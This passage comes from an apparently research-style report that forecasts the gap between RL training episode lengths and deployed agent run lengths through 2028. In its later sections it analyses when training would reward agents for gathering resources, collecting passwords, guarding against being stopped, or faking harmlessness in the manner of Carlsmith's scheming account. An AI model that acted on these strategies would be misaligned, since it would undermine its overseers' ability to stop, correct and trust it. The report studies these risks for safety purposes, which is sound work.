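The gap is probably small for ordinary work. Agents can finish most tasks within their time horizon in a few hours, and many requests take far less, so a typical deployed run may well be shorter than one of Alibaba's rollouts. For the longest runs without human involvement, the gap is a factor of roughly 10 to 60. The figure for the first Fermat project is higher, but that project was done by a team of agents under human direction, so the figure is relevant only if the agents' memory and goals carry over from one run to the next.

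The gap is smaller for members of a team when measured in tokens. The second Fermat project used roughly 2 billion output tokens, about a third as many as the first, for an average of 2 million per agent. A rollout of the larger Qwen model had about 700,000 tokens, including text from tools. If the model wrote all of them, the average agent in the project wrote about 3 times as many tokens as the model did in a rollout. If the model wrote a quarter of them, as in the bug repair, the ratio is about 11.

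Most of these estimates also compare one company's deployed runs with another's training. Anthropic and OpenAI may train on much longer episodes than Alibaba. If Anthropic's longest rollouts lasted 12 hours, for example, the gap for the AES attack would be only sixfold. The Qwen comparison avoids this problem because both figures come from Alibaba. That run lasted 125 hours, about 28 times as long as the probable limit on the model's rollouts.

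## Whether the gap will narrow or widen

The length gap grows if deployed runs lengthen faster than training episodes. Developers publish too few episode lengths for anyone to extrapolate the gap directly, so a forecast has to start from the factors that determine it. These are mainly the computing power available for rollouts, the number of rollouts developers divide it among, and how quickly agents become able to do longer tasks.

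### A growth model

Rearranging the budget equation gives the rollout length that a developer can afford:

L = B / (S × M × p)

Suppose the number of tokens the budget can buy, B/p, grows K-fold a year, and the number of rollouts, S × M, grows R-fold. The affordable length then grows K/R-fold. In deployment, suppose agents' time horizon grows H-fold a year, users give them tasks as long as the horizon allows, and the amount of human work an agent completes per token grows A-fold. Deployed runs then become H/A times as long in tokens each year, and the length gap grows by a factor of

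(H × R) / (A × K)

The gap widens if this is above 1 and narrows if it is below 1.

*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li at Epoch AI, gives the best public figure for K. It estimates how much the capacity to run agents grew, across all AI chips sold to date, in the year to mid-2026. If training rollouts keep the same share of this capacity and their number stays fixed, K is 4.6 and R is 1. If horizons double every 3.6 months, slightly faster than METR's four months, H is about 10. If A is 1, the gap then grows about 2.2-fold a year.

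Readers who disagree with these assumptions can change them:

| Assumption changed | H | R | A | K | Yearly change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | × 2.2 |
| Horizons double every 4 months | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | × 1.7 |
| Horizons double every 196 days | 3.6 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | × 0.8 |
| Capacity grows more slowly | 10 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 | × 3.0 |
| Capacity grows faster at a leading company | 10 | 1 | 1 | 7 | × 1.4 |
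| The developer halves the number of rollouts each year | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.6 | × 1.1 |
| Agents do twice as much work per token each year | 10 | 1 | 2 | 4.6 | × 1.1 |
| Users lengthen tasks only fourfold a year | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 | × 0.9 |

To hold the gap constant under the original assumptions, a developer would have to cut the number of rollouts by about 54% each year. Starting from DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million, that would leave 1.1 million after two years, about as many as NVIDIA used for Nemotron 3 Super, and about 110,000 after five. So a developer could do this for a couple of years, but probably not for five.

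### How reliable the inputs are

Epoch AI's measure of capacity suits long rollouts well because it is based on requests that resemble a model call late in a long rollout. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on iXBT, it counts how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens of context in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. The 90% range for the year's growth in total capacity is 4.2- to 5.1-fold.

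Policy updates depend more on ordinary computing power, and the chips' peak 8-bit performance grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. If rollouts take three quarters of a training run's GPU time and updates take the rest, the two rates together give a K of about 3.9.

Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, a smaller increase than that of total capacity. Part of the recent jump came from the move from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300, which can serve about eight times as many agent requests. The next step, to the VR200, should bring only a 2.2-fold gain. These figures are calculated, and when Epoch AI tested the GB300 with Kimi K3, it measured about half the predicted throughput.

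The leading companies may do better than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic's spending on computing is also growing fourfold. If a company's computing power grows fourfold and newer chips help it as much as they helped the industry (4.6/2.6, or about 1.8 times), K is about 7.

Training has to compete for computing with AI companies' own use of agents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents has been doubling roughly every month. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's daily use rose 62% from September to October 2026. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would trade to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing. If their employers value the agents as highly, the share of computing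 left for training rollouts could fall.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Lengthening or shortening a 3.6-month doubling time by 10% makes H 8 or 13, so the gap would grow 1.8- or 2.8-fold a year. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used more skilled people on its harder tasks. If it did, that could distort the trend.

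Agents can speed up relative to humans in two ways, with different effects on the gap. If servers generate text faster, a run of a million tokens takes less time in both training and deployment, and the gap in tokens doesn't change. If the model needs fewer steps for the same work, A rises and deployed runs on a given task get shorter. The training budget still pays for as many tokens as before, so the developer can train on tasks that would take a human longer.

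The weakest assumption is that deployed runs will lengthen as fast as horizons. If run length grew tenfold a year for two years, Alibaba's 125-hour run would become a 12,500-hour run. That run would take about 17 months, so an agent would have to start by the summer of 2027 to finish before the end of 2028. Companies will probably divide such large tasks among many agents instead, as Anthropic did in its second Fermat project.

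Cost may also discourage very long runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement for the same money. Agents achieve more than humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT Speedrun with up to $10,000 per run, and estimated horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, while human contributors needed roughly $2,500 of labor per 1%. Newer models may do much better, but if agents' returns still diminish faster than humans' as budgets grow, users have a reason to stop a run long before the agent reaches the limit of its abilities.

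### How long the calendar allows

Even a developer with unlimited money has to finish training in time to release the model. From the minimum duration of asynchronous training, the longest rollout that fits is

T = 24 × days × (d + 1) / S

hours, where d is again the highest staleness allowed and S the number of updates. A 60-day run of 500 updates with a staleness of 3 has room for rollouts of about 11.5 hours.

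| Days | Updates | Staleness | Longest rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 500 | 3 | 11.5 hours |
| 30 | 500 | 3 | 5.8 hours |
| 120 | 500 | 3 | 23 hours |
| 60 | 1,000 | 3 | 5.8 hours |
| 60 | 250 | 3 | 23 hours |
| 60 | 500 | 1 | 5.8 hours |
| 60 | 500 | 7 | 23 hours |
| 60 | 250 | 7 | 46 hours |
| 60 | 100 | 7 | 115 hours |

Money and time therefore set separate limits on rollout length, and the lower one applies. The longest rollouts in Alibaba's larger run probably lasted about 4.5 hours. A developer who started at that length and increased it 4.6-fold a year, with the same mix of writing and waiting, would reach 11.5 hours in about seven months. With 250 updates and a staleness of 7, the developer would reach the 46-hour limit after about 18 months. After that, a larger budget could pay for more rollouts but couldn't make them longer.

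None of the three numbers in the formula seems likely to grow severalfold every year. A company that releases a new model every few months can't spend half a year on one stage of training, and a model may not learn much from very few updates. By 2028, the time limit may therefore matter more than cost for a developer with a large budget.

The limit is less strict if only part of the training uses the longest rollouts. Suppose the developer makes 400 updates with short rollouts in the first 30 days and spends the other 30 days on 100 updates with long ones. At a staleness of 7, the long rollouts can last up to 58 hours. KLong's training also used its longest time limit at the end.

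### What could narrow it

Faster generation would fit more work into the same number of hours, but how much more depends on how long the model spends waiting for tools. If a 12-hour rollout is half generation and half tool time, doubling the generation speed shortens it to 9 hours, and no improvement in the model's servers can bring it below 6. Much of the GB300's advantage comes from serving more rollouts at once, which lowers the cost of each but doesn't necessarily make any of them finish sooner.

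Falling prices help some developers more than others. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9- and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a faster fall than for any other transformative technology in history. A developer training a small model to do what a large one did a year ago can afford much longer episodes. Leading companies benefit less because they train their newest models, and the list prices used earlier for leading models' output rose between 2025 and 2026.

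Tolerance of staleness has more room to grow. If methods that work at a staleness of 31 on small models also worked on large ones, a 60-day run of 500 updates could use 92-hour rollouts. So far, the evidence for large models only goes up to a staleness of about 8.

Developers could also run fewer rollouts and learn more from each. With a reliable value model, one rollout per task can replace a group of 16. With the same number of tasks, the same budget would then allow rollouts 16 times as long, a one-time gain equal to nearly two years of growth in capacity. In practice, developers would probably use some of that gain to train on more tasks.

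Longer episodes also need suitable tasks, which take a lot of skilled work to build. ryan_greenblatt guessed in September 2025 that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of training environments. An agent would then need an 80% horizon of at least 24 hours to do it mostly alone, which he expected in about three years. Naam's figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* put the benchmark horizon of recent OpenAI models at roughly nine hours (33 times 16 minutes). If that doubled every four months, it would reach 24 hours in about six months, much sooner than he expected. However, benchmark horizons may be misleading for work like building environments. ryan_greenblatt also expected AI's help to increase gradually rather than jump at some threshold.

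### Learning on the job

The most direct way to close the gap would be to train on deployed runs. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies are wasting their most valuable data. He estimates that 30–50% of their computing goes to running models, and that almost none of this work improves the models. Yet a company could learn from deployment what customers use the model for and what mistakes it makes in real work.

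If a developer trained on deployed runs, customers would be paying for the rollouts. Learning from a customer's three-day run would cost the developer little beyond the policy update. If the developer could score the outcome and assign credit across the whole run, the training episode would be as long as the deployed run, and the gap for that run, measured as a ratio, would be 1.

Training on deployed runs is hard for three reasons. Most of these runs have no reliable score, since a customer who accepts a program may not find its faults for months. Each run happens once, on a project that keeps changing, so there is no group of attempts to compare. And if the developer is still updating the model, a run that lasts for weeks is very stale by the time it ends. Training from single rollouts with a value model addresses the second problem but makes the first worse, because the value model also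 has to learn from the scores.

Some people in the industry doubt that learning of this kind is necessary. In Patel's account of their argument, new employees often take six months to become productive, but a model with a large enough context window could hold all six months of experience there and learn from it without changing its weights. Models learn much less efficiently than humans during training, but the results of that training are shared across billions of sessions. Users depend more on how well the model learns within a session, which training has been improving.

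Patel replies that whatever a model learns this way is lost when the session ends, and that a cache that grows with every user's experience would become unmanageable. This seems right as a criticism of relying on context windows alone for memory, but it is less convincing as an argument that the length gap has to close. An agent with notes, files and a good summary might work for months without ever being trained on the outcome of a month-long task, in which case better memory would widen the gap.

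### Tasks that developers can't repeat

Patel's other argument more clearly suggests that the gap will widen. AI companies are betting that training on millions of tasks with checkable outcomes will produce general skill at long, open-ended projects. Patel thinks a task must also be "grindable", meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that behaves the same way each time. A coding task qualifies because a thousand agents can each have an identical copy of the repository.

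Patel's example of the difference is computer use, in which a model operates ordinary websites and programs. It is easy to check whether an agent bought the right item, but progress has been slower than in coding. A thousand agents can't all practice the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build copies of popular websites and programs, but this takes a lot of labor. Patel also mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good training data with images and the amount of context that video takes up. The example therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the difficulty of practicing has slowed progress.

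A likely remedy is for models to build accurate copies of programs. Patel expects computer use to improve greatly once they can, and notes that building the copies is also good coding practice. Alibaba's library-building tasks are a small step in that direction.

Tasks such as running a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election are much harder to copy. The result may take months or years, and nobody can replay the election a thousand times with one decision changed to see which decision mattered. If a task needs ten replies from a customer who takes a day to answer each message, every rollout lasts about ten days, and extra GPUs don't shorten it.

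A simulated customer could answer in seconds, so ten days of work might fit into an hour, and training could still credit an early decision for its effect on the last reply. This is one reason to measure the gap in model calls as well as hours. A developer with a good simulator might train an agent on a year of simulated business in rollouts that each last no more than a day. But the agent can learn the wrong lesson from errors in the simulator, and the developer may have no real outcomes to check the simulator against.

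Slow or expensive grading has a similar effect even when the work is fast. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is unclear or takes a long time to confirm, and gives choosing a new research direction as an example. An agent could write a research plan in ten minutes, but the developer might need a year to find out whether it was good. A panel of experts could grade the plan sooner, but training would then reward plans for convincing experts rather than for turning out well.

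### When short training is good enough

The Sudoku experiments and KLong's training by imitation both suggest that short episodes can produce nearly the same skills as long ones. If such results hold for real work, companies will keep training episodes short because they are cheaper. The gap will then widen as deployed runs lengthen, and a wide gap can be a sign that training works well.

Patel suspects that skills carry over less well than this, and cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that models can do worse with very long contexts if a company trains them at a short context length and then serves them at a longer one. Patel takes this as a hint that training on short tasks doesn't necessarily prepare a model for long ones, but admits that this may be reading too much into the remark. It probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model processes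 at once, and a developer can train at a very long context in an episode that lasts 20 minutes.

Deployments without a natural end can also widen the gap, even if the model and its training stay the same. If the longest training episodes last 12 hours and a company keeps an agent on customer service for a year, the deployment is 730 times as long as those episodes in clock time, and a second year doubles that ratio. The ratio is meaningful only to the extent that the agent's decisions in January affect what it can do in December.

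### The slowdown that some forecasters expected

The growth model assumes that horizons keep growing at their recent rate. By early 2026, some forecasters expected a slowdown, because companies had increased reinforcement learning very quickly from a small base and couldn't keep doing so. For example, if reinforcement learning grows from 2% to 40% of a company's computing in two years, while total computing grows fourfold a year, the computing used for reinforcement learning grows about 18-fold a year. Once its share stops rising, it can grow only fourfold a year, which means about half as many doublings. If horizons depend mainly on this computing, they would also double about half as often, with a doubling time close to the 196 days that METR (2026) found over the longer period since GPT-2.

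No such slowdown had appeared in the main benchmarks by November 2026. The strongest evidence comes from METR's August-to-October investigation at Anthropic. Rodriguez reports that METR found Anthropic improving its models about twice as fast as a year before on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing did not cause the speedup. Its best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

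The result surprised many forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post on the investigation, notes that ryan_greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He had argued in 2025 that steady trends already include a stream of advances that each look revolutionary to people inside the companies. Better training environments were one such advance, so he did not expect them to push progress above the trend.

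The Anthropic result should be treated with caution. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also says that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later speedup. According to the newsletter post, the public models alone fit a single jump in ability followed by growth at the old rate, and the continuing acceleration appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

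Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in several measures of AI capability, starting around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are hard to check. The 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks has grown slowly, which is consistent with that warning, but those data cover only a few months.

The forecast of a slowdown in 2026 was therefore probably wrong for benchmark tasks, but its reasoning could still be sound. Limits on computing may be holding back progress while AI's contribution to research more than makes up for them. If that contribution stopped growing, the slowdown could arrive in 2027 or 2028.

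A slowdown in horizon growth might narrow the gap less than the growth model implies. With horizons doubling every 196 days and K at 4.6, the gap shrinks by about a fifth each year. But rollout capacity was growing faster than the industry's total computing because reinforcement learning was taking a larger share of it every year. When that share levels off, training episodes and horizons both lose this extra source of growth at the same time.

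### Scenarios to the end of 2028

The scenarios below compare a leading developer's longest training episodes with the longest run it has reported of one agent working on one assigned project without human help. Both lengths are in wall-clock hours. The comparison excludes standing jobs such as monitoring, which run until someone switches the agent off. Alibaba's gap on this measure is about 28. The probabilities are the report's own estimates and rest on judgment as much as on the growth model.

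| Gap at the end of 2028 | Probability | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 20% | Large models tolerate much more staleness, or developers learn from scored deployed runs that last for days |
| 10 to 100 | 40% | Training episodes reach one to three days, while the longest projects by one agent take weeks or a few months |
| Above 100 | 25% | Episodes stay below about 12 hours because shorter training works well enough, while single agents work for months |
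| No meaningful figure | 15% | Models learn continuously in use, so training and deployment are no longer separate |

A gap of 10 to 100 is the most likely outcome, even though the growth model predicts about 130 after two years. Deployed runs are unlikely to lengthen tenfold a year for long, since large projects can go to teams and a run can't last longer than the time available. A gap below 10 would be hard to achieve because training time is also limited. If an agent works alone for 60 days, a gap below 10 requires training episodes of more than six days. With episodes that long, a 60-day training run with a staleness of 7 has room for only 80 updates.

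Most deployed runs will be much shorter than the record runs, because people will keep giving agents quick requests. There is about a 90% chance that the median deployed run at the end of 2028 will still be shorter than the longest training episodes.

Very rapid progress would make all of these estimates less reliable. *Quickly, There's No Time*, another newsletter post, reports that the AI Futures Project, Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report. It estimates a somewhat less than even chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. Such systems could greatly lengthen deployed runs, but they could also find training methods that remove the limits described here. The post also says that companies or governments may slow or pause development, which could keep training and deployment lengths near their present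 values.

Several observations should change the probabilities:

- If a leading developer reports a main training run, and not just an experiment, with many rollouts over 24 hours before the end of 2027, the chance of a gap below 10 should rise to about 35%. The same applies if a large model trains stably for hundreds of updates at a staleness above 30.
- A controlled comparison would be the best evidence for widening. If models trained on two-hour and twelve-hour episodes at equal cost did equally well on week-long projects, the chance of a gap above 100 should rise to about 40%.
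- If horizons return to doubling every six or seven months while capacity for agents still grows at least threefold a year, about 10 percentage points should move from the widest range to the narrowest.
- If a company starts updating a widely used model's weights every day from the results of customers' work, the chance that the comparison loses its meaning should at least double.
- If companies mostly report projects by large teams, with no single agent working for more than a few days, a gap above 100 becomes unlikely, perhaps 10%.

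## What the length gap does to strategies that pay off slowly

Some actions take an agent time now but save it time later, such as writing a tool, asking for a faster machine, collecting passwords or backing up its work. Computing power, money, access and protection against interruption help with almost any long task, so AI safety researchers worry that capable agents will gather more of them than their tasks need. Whether training encourages this depends partly on whether the benefit arrives before the scorer grades the episode.

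### A break-even model

Suppose an agent produces one unit of output per hour. It can also spend c hours on an investment that raises its rate to 1 + g units per hour. It has T hours in total, and its score is its total output. Without the investment it produces T units, and with it (1 + g)(T − c). Investing therefore pays only if

T > c(1 + g) / g

With c = 1 and g = 0.25, the threshold is 5 hours.

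| Time available | Output without investing | Output with investing | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 2 | 1.25 | −37.5% |
| 4.5 hours | 4.5 | 4.375 | −2.8% |
| 12 hours | 12 | 13.75 | +14.6% |
| 50 hours | 50 | 61.25 | +22.5% |

If one rollout in a group of eight 2-hour rollouts makes the investment, it scores 0.66 below the group average, so the policy update makes investing less likely. In a group of 50-hour rollouts, a rollout that invests scores 9.84 above average. At 4.5 hours, the difference is so small that ordinary variation between rollouts would probably hide it, and training would have little effect either way.

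The formula also gives the longest investment that is worthwhile in a given time. With a 25% gain, the limit is one fifth of the time available. That is 54 minutes in a 4.5-hour episode, the probable limit in Alibaba's larger training run, and 25 hours in the 125-hour run that Alibaba demonstrated. An investment that takes between 54 minutes and 25 hours is therefore a net loss in training but a net gain in deployment. The ratio of the two limits equals the length gap. If that gap is between 10 and 100 in 2028, as seems most likely, the longest worthwhile investment will be 10 to 100 times as long in deployment as in training.

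Short episodes don't discourage strategies that take little time to set up. If an agent spends six minutes copying a password and then works 25% faster, it has made up the lost time after half an hour. Even a fairly short episode therefore rewards the copying, unless the scorer penalizes it.

Many coding tasks are graded pass or fail, so producing more than the tests require earns no extra reward. On these tasks, an investment helps only if it makes a pass more likely or if training also rewards speed. If the goal is to finish a job of W units as early as possible, the threshold is the same, with W in place of T.

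A long run also leaves time to invest repeatedly. If each hour of investing adds another 0.25 units to the hourly rate, the best plan for a 50-hour run is to invest for 23 hours, which produces 182 units. If each hour multiplies the rate by 1.25, the best plan is to invest for 45 hours. Real investments would run into diminishing returns long before that, but the best plan for a long run could still look very different from anything in a 2-hour episode.

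The calculation is slightly different for protection against being stopped. Suppose there is a 1% chance each hour that someone stops the agent, and the agent can remove this risk by spending an hour on it. If stopped, it keeps the output it has already produced. In a 2-hour run, spending the hour lowers the expected output from 1.98 units to 1. In a 50-hour run, it raises the expected output from about 39 units to 49. The break-even run length is about 14.5 hours. However, people rarely interrupt training rollouts, so even very long episodes wouldn't reward protection unless the developer included interruptions.

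### Three readings

The arithmetic shows which strategies training rewards, but not what a model learns from those rewards. There are at least three views.

The most reassuring possibility is that short training episodes protect against strategies that pay off slowly. A one-hour investment never pays off for a model that trains on 2-hour tasks, so training discourages the model from making one. The model still avoids such investments in deployment, so it gathers little even in a 50-hour run and loses about 18% of its potential output. The bias toward fast solutions in some asynchronous systems would strengthen this habit.

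The general-rule view is that the model learns when an investment is worth making. In a 2-hour episode, a model that never makes one-hour investments behaves the same as one that makes them only when more than five hours remain, so they score the same. Short tasks can still teach the general rule, because small investments are worth making within them and large ones aren't. On this view, the model starts making large investments once someone gives it a long task, and developers first see this in deployment. If the view is right, the amount of gathering should rise with the time the model believes it has left, and fall near the end of a run.

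On the direct-teaching view, a model gathers resources if its training episodes were long enough for gathering to increase total reward. Gathering should then become more common as developers lengthen episodes beyond that point. Closing the length gap removes the protection that short episodes provide, but developers can see the behavior in training transcripts and penalize it before release.

| View | Trained at 2 hours, deployed for 50 | Trained and deployed at 50 hours | Where gathering first appears |
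|---|---|---|---|
| Short episodes protect | Little gathering | No firm prediction | Nowhere, if training stays short |
| General rule | A lot, if the agent knows how long it has | A lot | In deployment, if training is short |
| Direct teaching | Little gathering | A lot | In training |

Short episodes could protect a model today and longer ones could teach it to gather resources later, so those two views are compatible. The view that the model has already learned a general rule contradicts the idea of protection and leads to different advice. Lengthening episodes gives up a safeguard if short ones protect the model, but if it has already learned the rule, there is no safeguard to lose, and longer episodes let developers see the behavior earlier. Long tests before release would do the same and cost less than long training.

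### Goals that end with the episode

So far, the agent has cared only about output before time runs out. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AIs might fake good behavior during training to gain power, distinguishes goals that end with the episode from goals that extend past it. A model might want as many gold coins as possible within the current ten minutes, or over all time. If training episodes last ten minutes and reward coins, both goals can earn the same reward. Carlsmith compares this to evolution, which has run for only a few billion years but has produced some humans who plan for the next trillion.

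Carlsmith also distinguishes two meanings of "episode". The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit a developer chooses, such as one game of chess. The incentivized episode is the period after an action over which training can directly penalize the model for ignoring the action's consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode can't exceed six months, and it may be far shorter. The incentivized episode is close to the training episode defined earlier, because both depend on which results affect an action's credit.

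A goal that ends with the episode limits how far ahead an AI has reason to plan. Suppose no AI could seize power for at least six months. A model that cares only about its reward in a shorter episode would gain nothing by helping to prepare for a takeover, and might even report other AIs' plans if that earned a reward. Carlsmith warns that this is less reassuring as episodes get longer, and that the limit can fail in unexpected ways. If developers sometimes edit the rewards of old episodes, a model might come to care that nobody ever changes its recorded reward, which would give it a reason to keep power indefinitely.

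A goal that ends with the episode doesn't depend on the episode lasting a fixed number of hours. A model that learned to produce as much as possible before time runs out could treat a 50-hour deployment as one long episode. It would then have good reason to invest, but no reason to keep the resources afterward. By the break-even model, it should stop making one-hour investments once less than five hours remain. A model whose goal extends past the run might keep gathering resources until the end.

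An AI could also plan over a shorter period than the episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes AIs that seek reward on the current episode from AIs that seek the return on a single action. The second kind would find a large investment attractive only if its later benefits were credited to that action.

It may be hard to tell which kind of goal a model has. A model whose only goal is reward on the current episode will behave badly in a test that openly rewards bad behavior. A model with a longer-term goal may behave well in the test and wait. Carlsmith also notes that if developers simply train away the bad behavior they find, the model may learn to be more careful about showing it. On the direct-teaching view, the main advantage of closing the gap is that developers can see and correct bad behavior, and this problem weakens that advantage.

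Even a model that cares only about the current episode may pretend to be harmless if humans would otherwise shut it down before the episode ends. When an episode lasts for weeks, this can look much like long-term deception.

### When the boundaries leak

Real training environments don't always reset completely between episodes. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to use phones. Wiping a phone takes several minutes, so the system usually returns to the home screen instead. Files and clipboard contents can remain for the next episode, and the system can't undo a social media post. The developers treat this as useful practice for the real world, although they also wiped the phones occasionally in their first experiments.

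An agent could therefore leave something useful for a later episode. Whether training rewards this depends on how it assigns credit. Carlsmith describes a test in which an agent chooses each day between one point for itself and ten points for the next day's agent. Taking the single point earns less over time, but simple agents trained with the basic policy-gradient method learn to take it, according to work by Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith cites. The method credits the ten points to the actions taken on the day they arrive, not to the previous day's choice that produced them.

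So leaky boundaries don't necessarily lengthen the training episode, at least with this method. Carlsmith cautions that the result may depend on the training algorithm. Even if an agent gets no credit for leaving a file behind, training can still reward later agents for searching for leftover files and passwords.

Distant results can also influence training through predictions. A supervisor who judges long-term profit well could reward an agent today for decisions that seem likely to raise profit next year. Carlsmith doesn't count this as a longer incentivized episode, because the reward comes before the consequences, but points out that it could produce a model that plans far ahead. The value models that let developers stop rollouts early could have the same effect. If the score includes an estimate of what would happen later, a two-hour time limit is therefore weak evidence of protection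 against such planning.

### Which traits spread during training

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, provide a way to calculate whether reinforcement learning makes a behavior more or less common. They show that the change follows the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. For a trait that an observer can identify from the model's output, the equation is

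change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s measures how strongly a rollout shows the trait, and ω is the rollout's probability after a policy update divided by its probability before. Their covariance, Cov, is positive if rollouts with more of the trait tend to become more likely.

Suppose 10% of an agent's 2-hour rollouts contain a one-hour investment, and an update makes each of those rollouts 10% less likely. The covariance is −0.01, so the share falls to 9%. If every update reduces the share by the same proportion, 1.2% of rollouts contain the investment after 20 updates. Short episodes would protect against strategies that pay off slowly by making them rarer in this way.

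But a trait can also spread without causing any reward, if it tends to appear in successful rollouts. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. For example, an agent that reads all the documentation may be more likely both to fix a bug and to collect every password it finds. Training would then reinforce collecting passwords, even if the passwords never helped within the episode.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. They trained separate copies with suggestions that were right between 10% and 90% of the time. In testing, the copies whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. The equation closely matched the measured change in how much the suggestions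 influenced the model.

In a simpler simulation, a trait that didn't show up in any action couldn't spread, even when the settings linked it to reward. But a language model might still learn to make week-long investments from 2-hour episodes, because training on short tasks also changes what it does on long ones. The equation can measure this change only if researchers apply it to long runs, and it doesn't predict how behavior will carry over from one length to another.

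*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) presents a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked it on several reinforcement-learning setups. They hope such measurements can be used to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

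*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to work out when training favors reasoning about reward. In the model, sufficiently varied training makes such reasoning dominant even if it is rare at first. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety this takes, roughly following a power law. This is probably because rollouts in every environment reinforce a general strategy, while a habit suited to one environment gains only from rollouts there.

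The same argument should apply to investing. Developers train agents on thousands of environments, and the rule "invest if enough time remains" is useful in most of them, so it may well beat thousands of separate habits about which tools are worth building. This supports the general-rule view, although the toy model is about seeking reward rather than gathering resources.

A model's inclinations before reinforcement learning also matter. In Redwood Research's behavioral selection model, a pattern of thinking gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes gets the pattern reinforced, but the pattern's initial likelihood also affects the result. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about people who save money, build tools and seek promotion. An agent may therefore have learned that investing brings returns over long periods, even if none of its reinforcement-learning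 episodes showed it.

Good habits can carry over in the same way. OpenAI found that using reinforcement learning to train beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behavior on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training. If a model learns on short tasks to ask before using someone's password, it may also ask during a 50-hour run. A general rule about investing could then lead it to build more tools without taking access it shouldn't have.

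### Agents in sessions without resets

Most evidence on agents in long sessions is about whether they succeed at tasks. Voss (2026), in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*, describes *No Reset*, a paper by Romain Froger and colleagues. Froger and colleagues turned two benchmarks, GAIA2 and SWE-Bench Pro, into sequences of tasks in which the conversation, files and earlier mistakes carry over. Agents that did well on separate tasks were less reliable on these sequences. Training agents on whole sequences made them more reliable, including on kinds of task that weren't in the training.

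This suggests that agents not trained on sequences of tasks may be too disorganized in long sessions to gather resources well as a slow strategy, which offers some accidental protection. Training on sequences reduces the disorganization and so may weaken that protection. If the training also credits early actions for success on later tasks, it lengthens the training episode and can reward an agent for using the first task to prepare for the fifth. Voss reports no measurements of whether the agents gathered more than they needed.

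*CRONOS* (2026), an experiment with robots, comes closer to varying episode length. It compared control models trained in ordinary episodes with models trained in stretches four times as long, without the usual resets, and then gave them four tasks in a row. Both groups did about equally well on the first task. In sequences from training, the longer stretches raised success on the second task from 26% to 40% for one model and from 18% to 33% for another. By the fourth task, they had nearly doubled one model's success rate and tripled the other's. The change in resets may explain part of these gains, and success at moving objects is weak evidence about gathering resources.

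Agents can already benefit from what they save from earlier tasks. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), five agents worked through series of research tasks, either keeping their saved state between tasks or starting each task fresh. All five reached good solutions sooner, on average, when they kept it, and for several the advantage was larger on later tasks. In the break-even model, this means that the rate of work can rise over a long deployment, so an agent can gain from investing.

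In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data-analysis sessions, the agents' work looks a little like investing early and using the results later. They explored the data and built up code in the first part of a session. By the late stages, they took 4.3 fewer steps per user request on average and relied more on what they had already built. But they also checked less, which could let early mistakes survive. Wiping their accumulated work improved later accuracy when it had been poor and lowered it when it had been good. The agents may have just become less thorough, so this pattern isn't good evidence that they planned around the time remaining.

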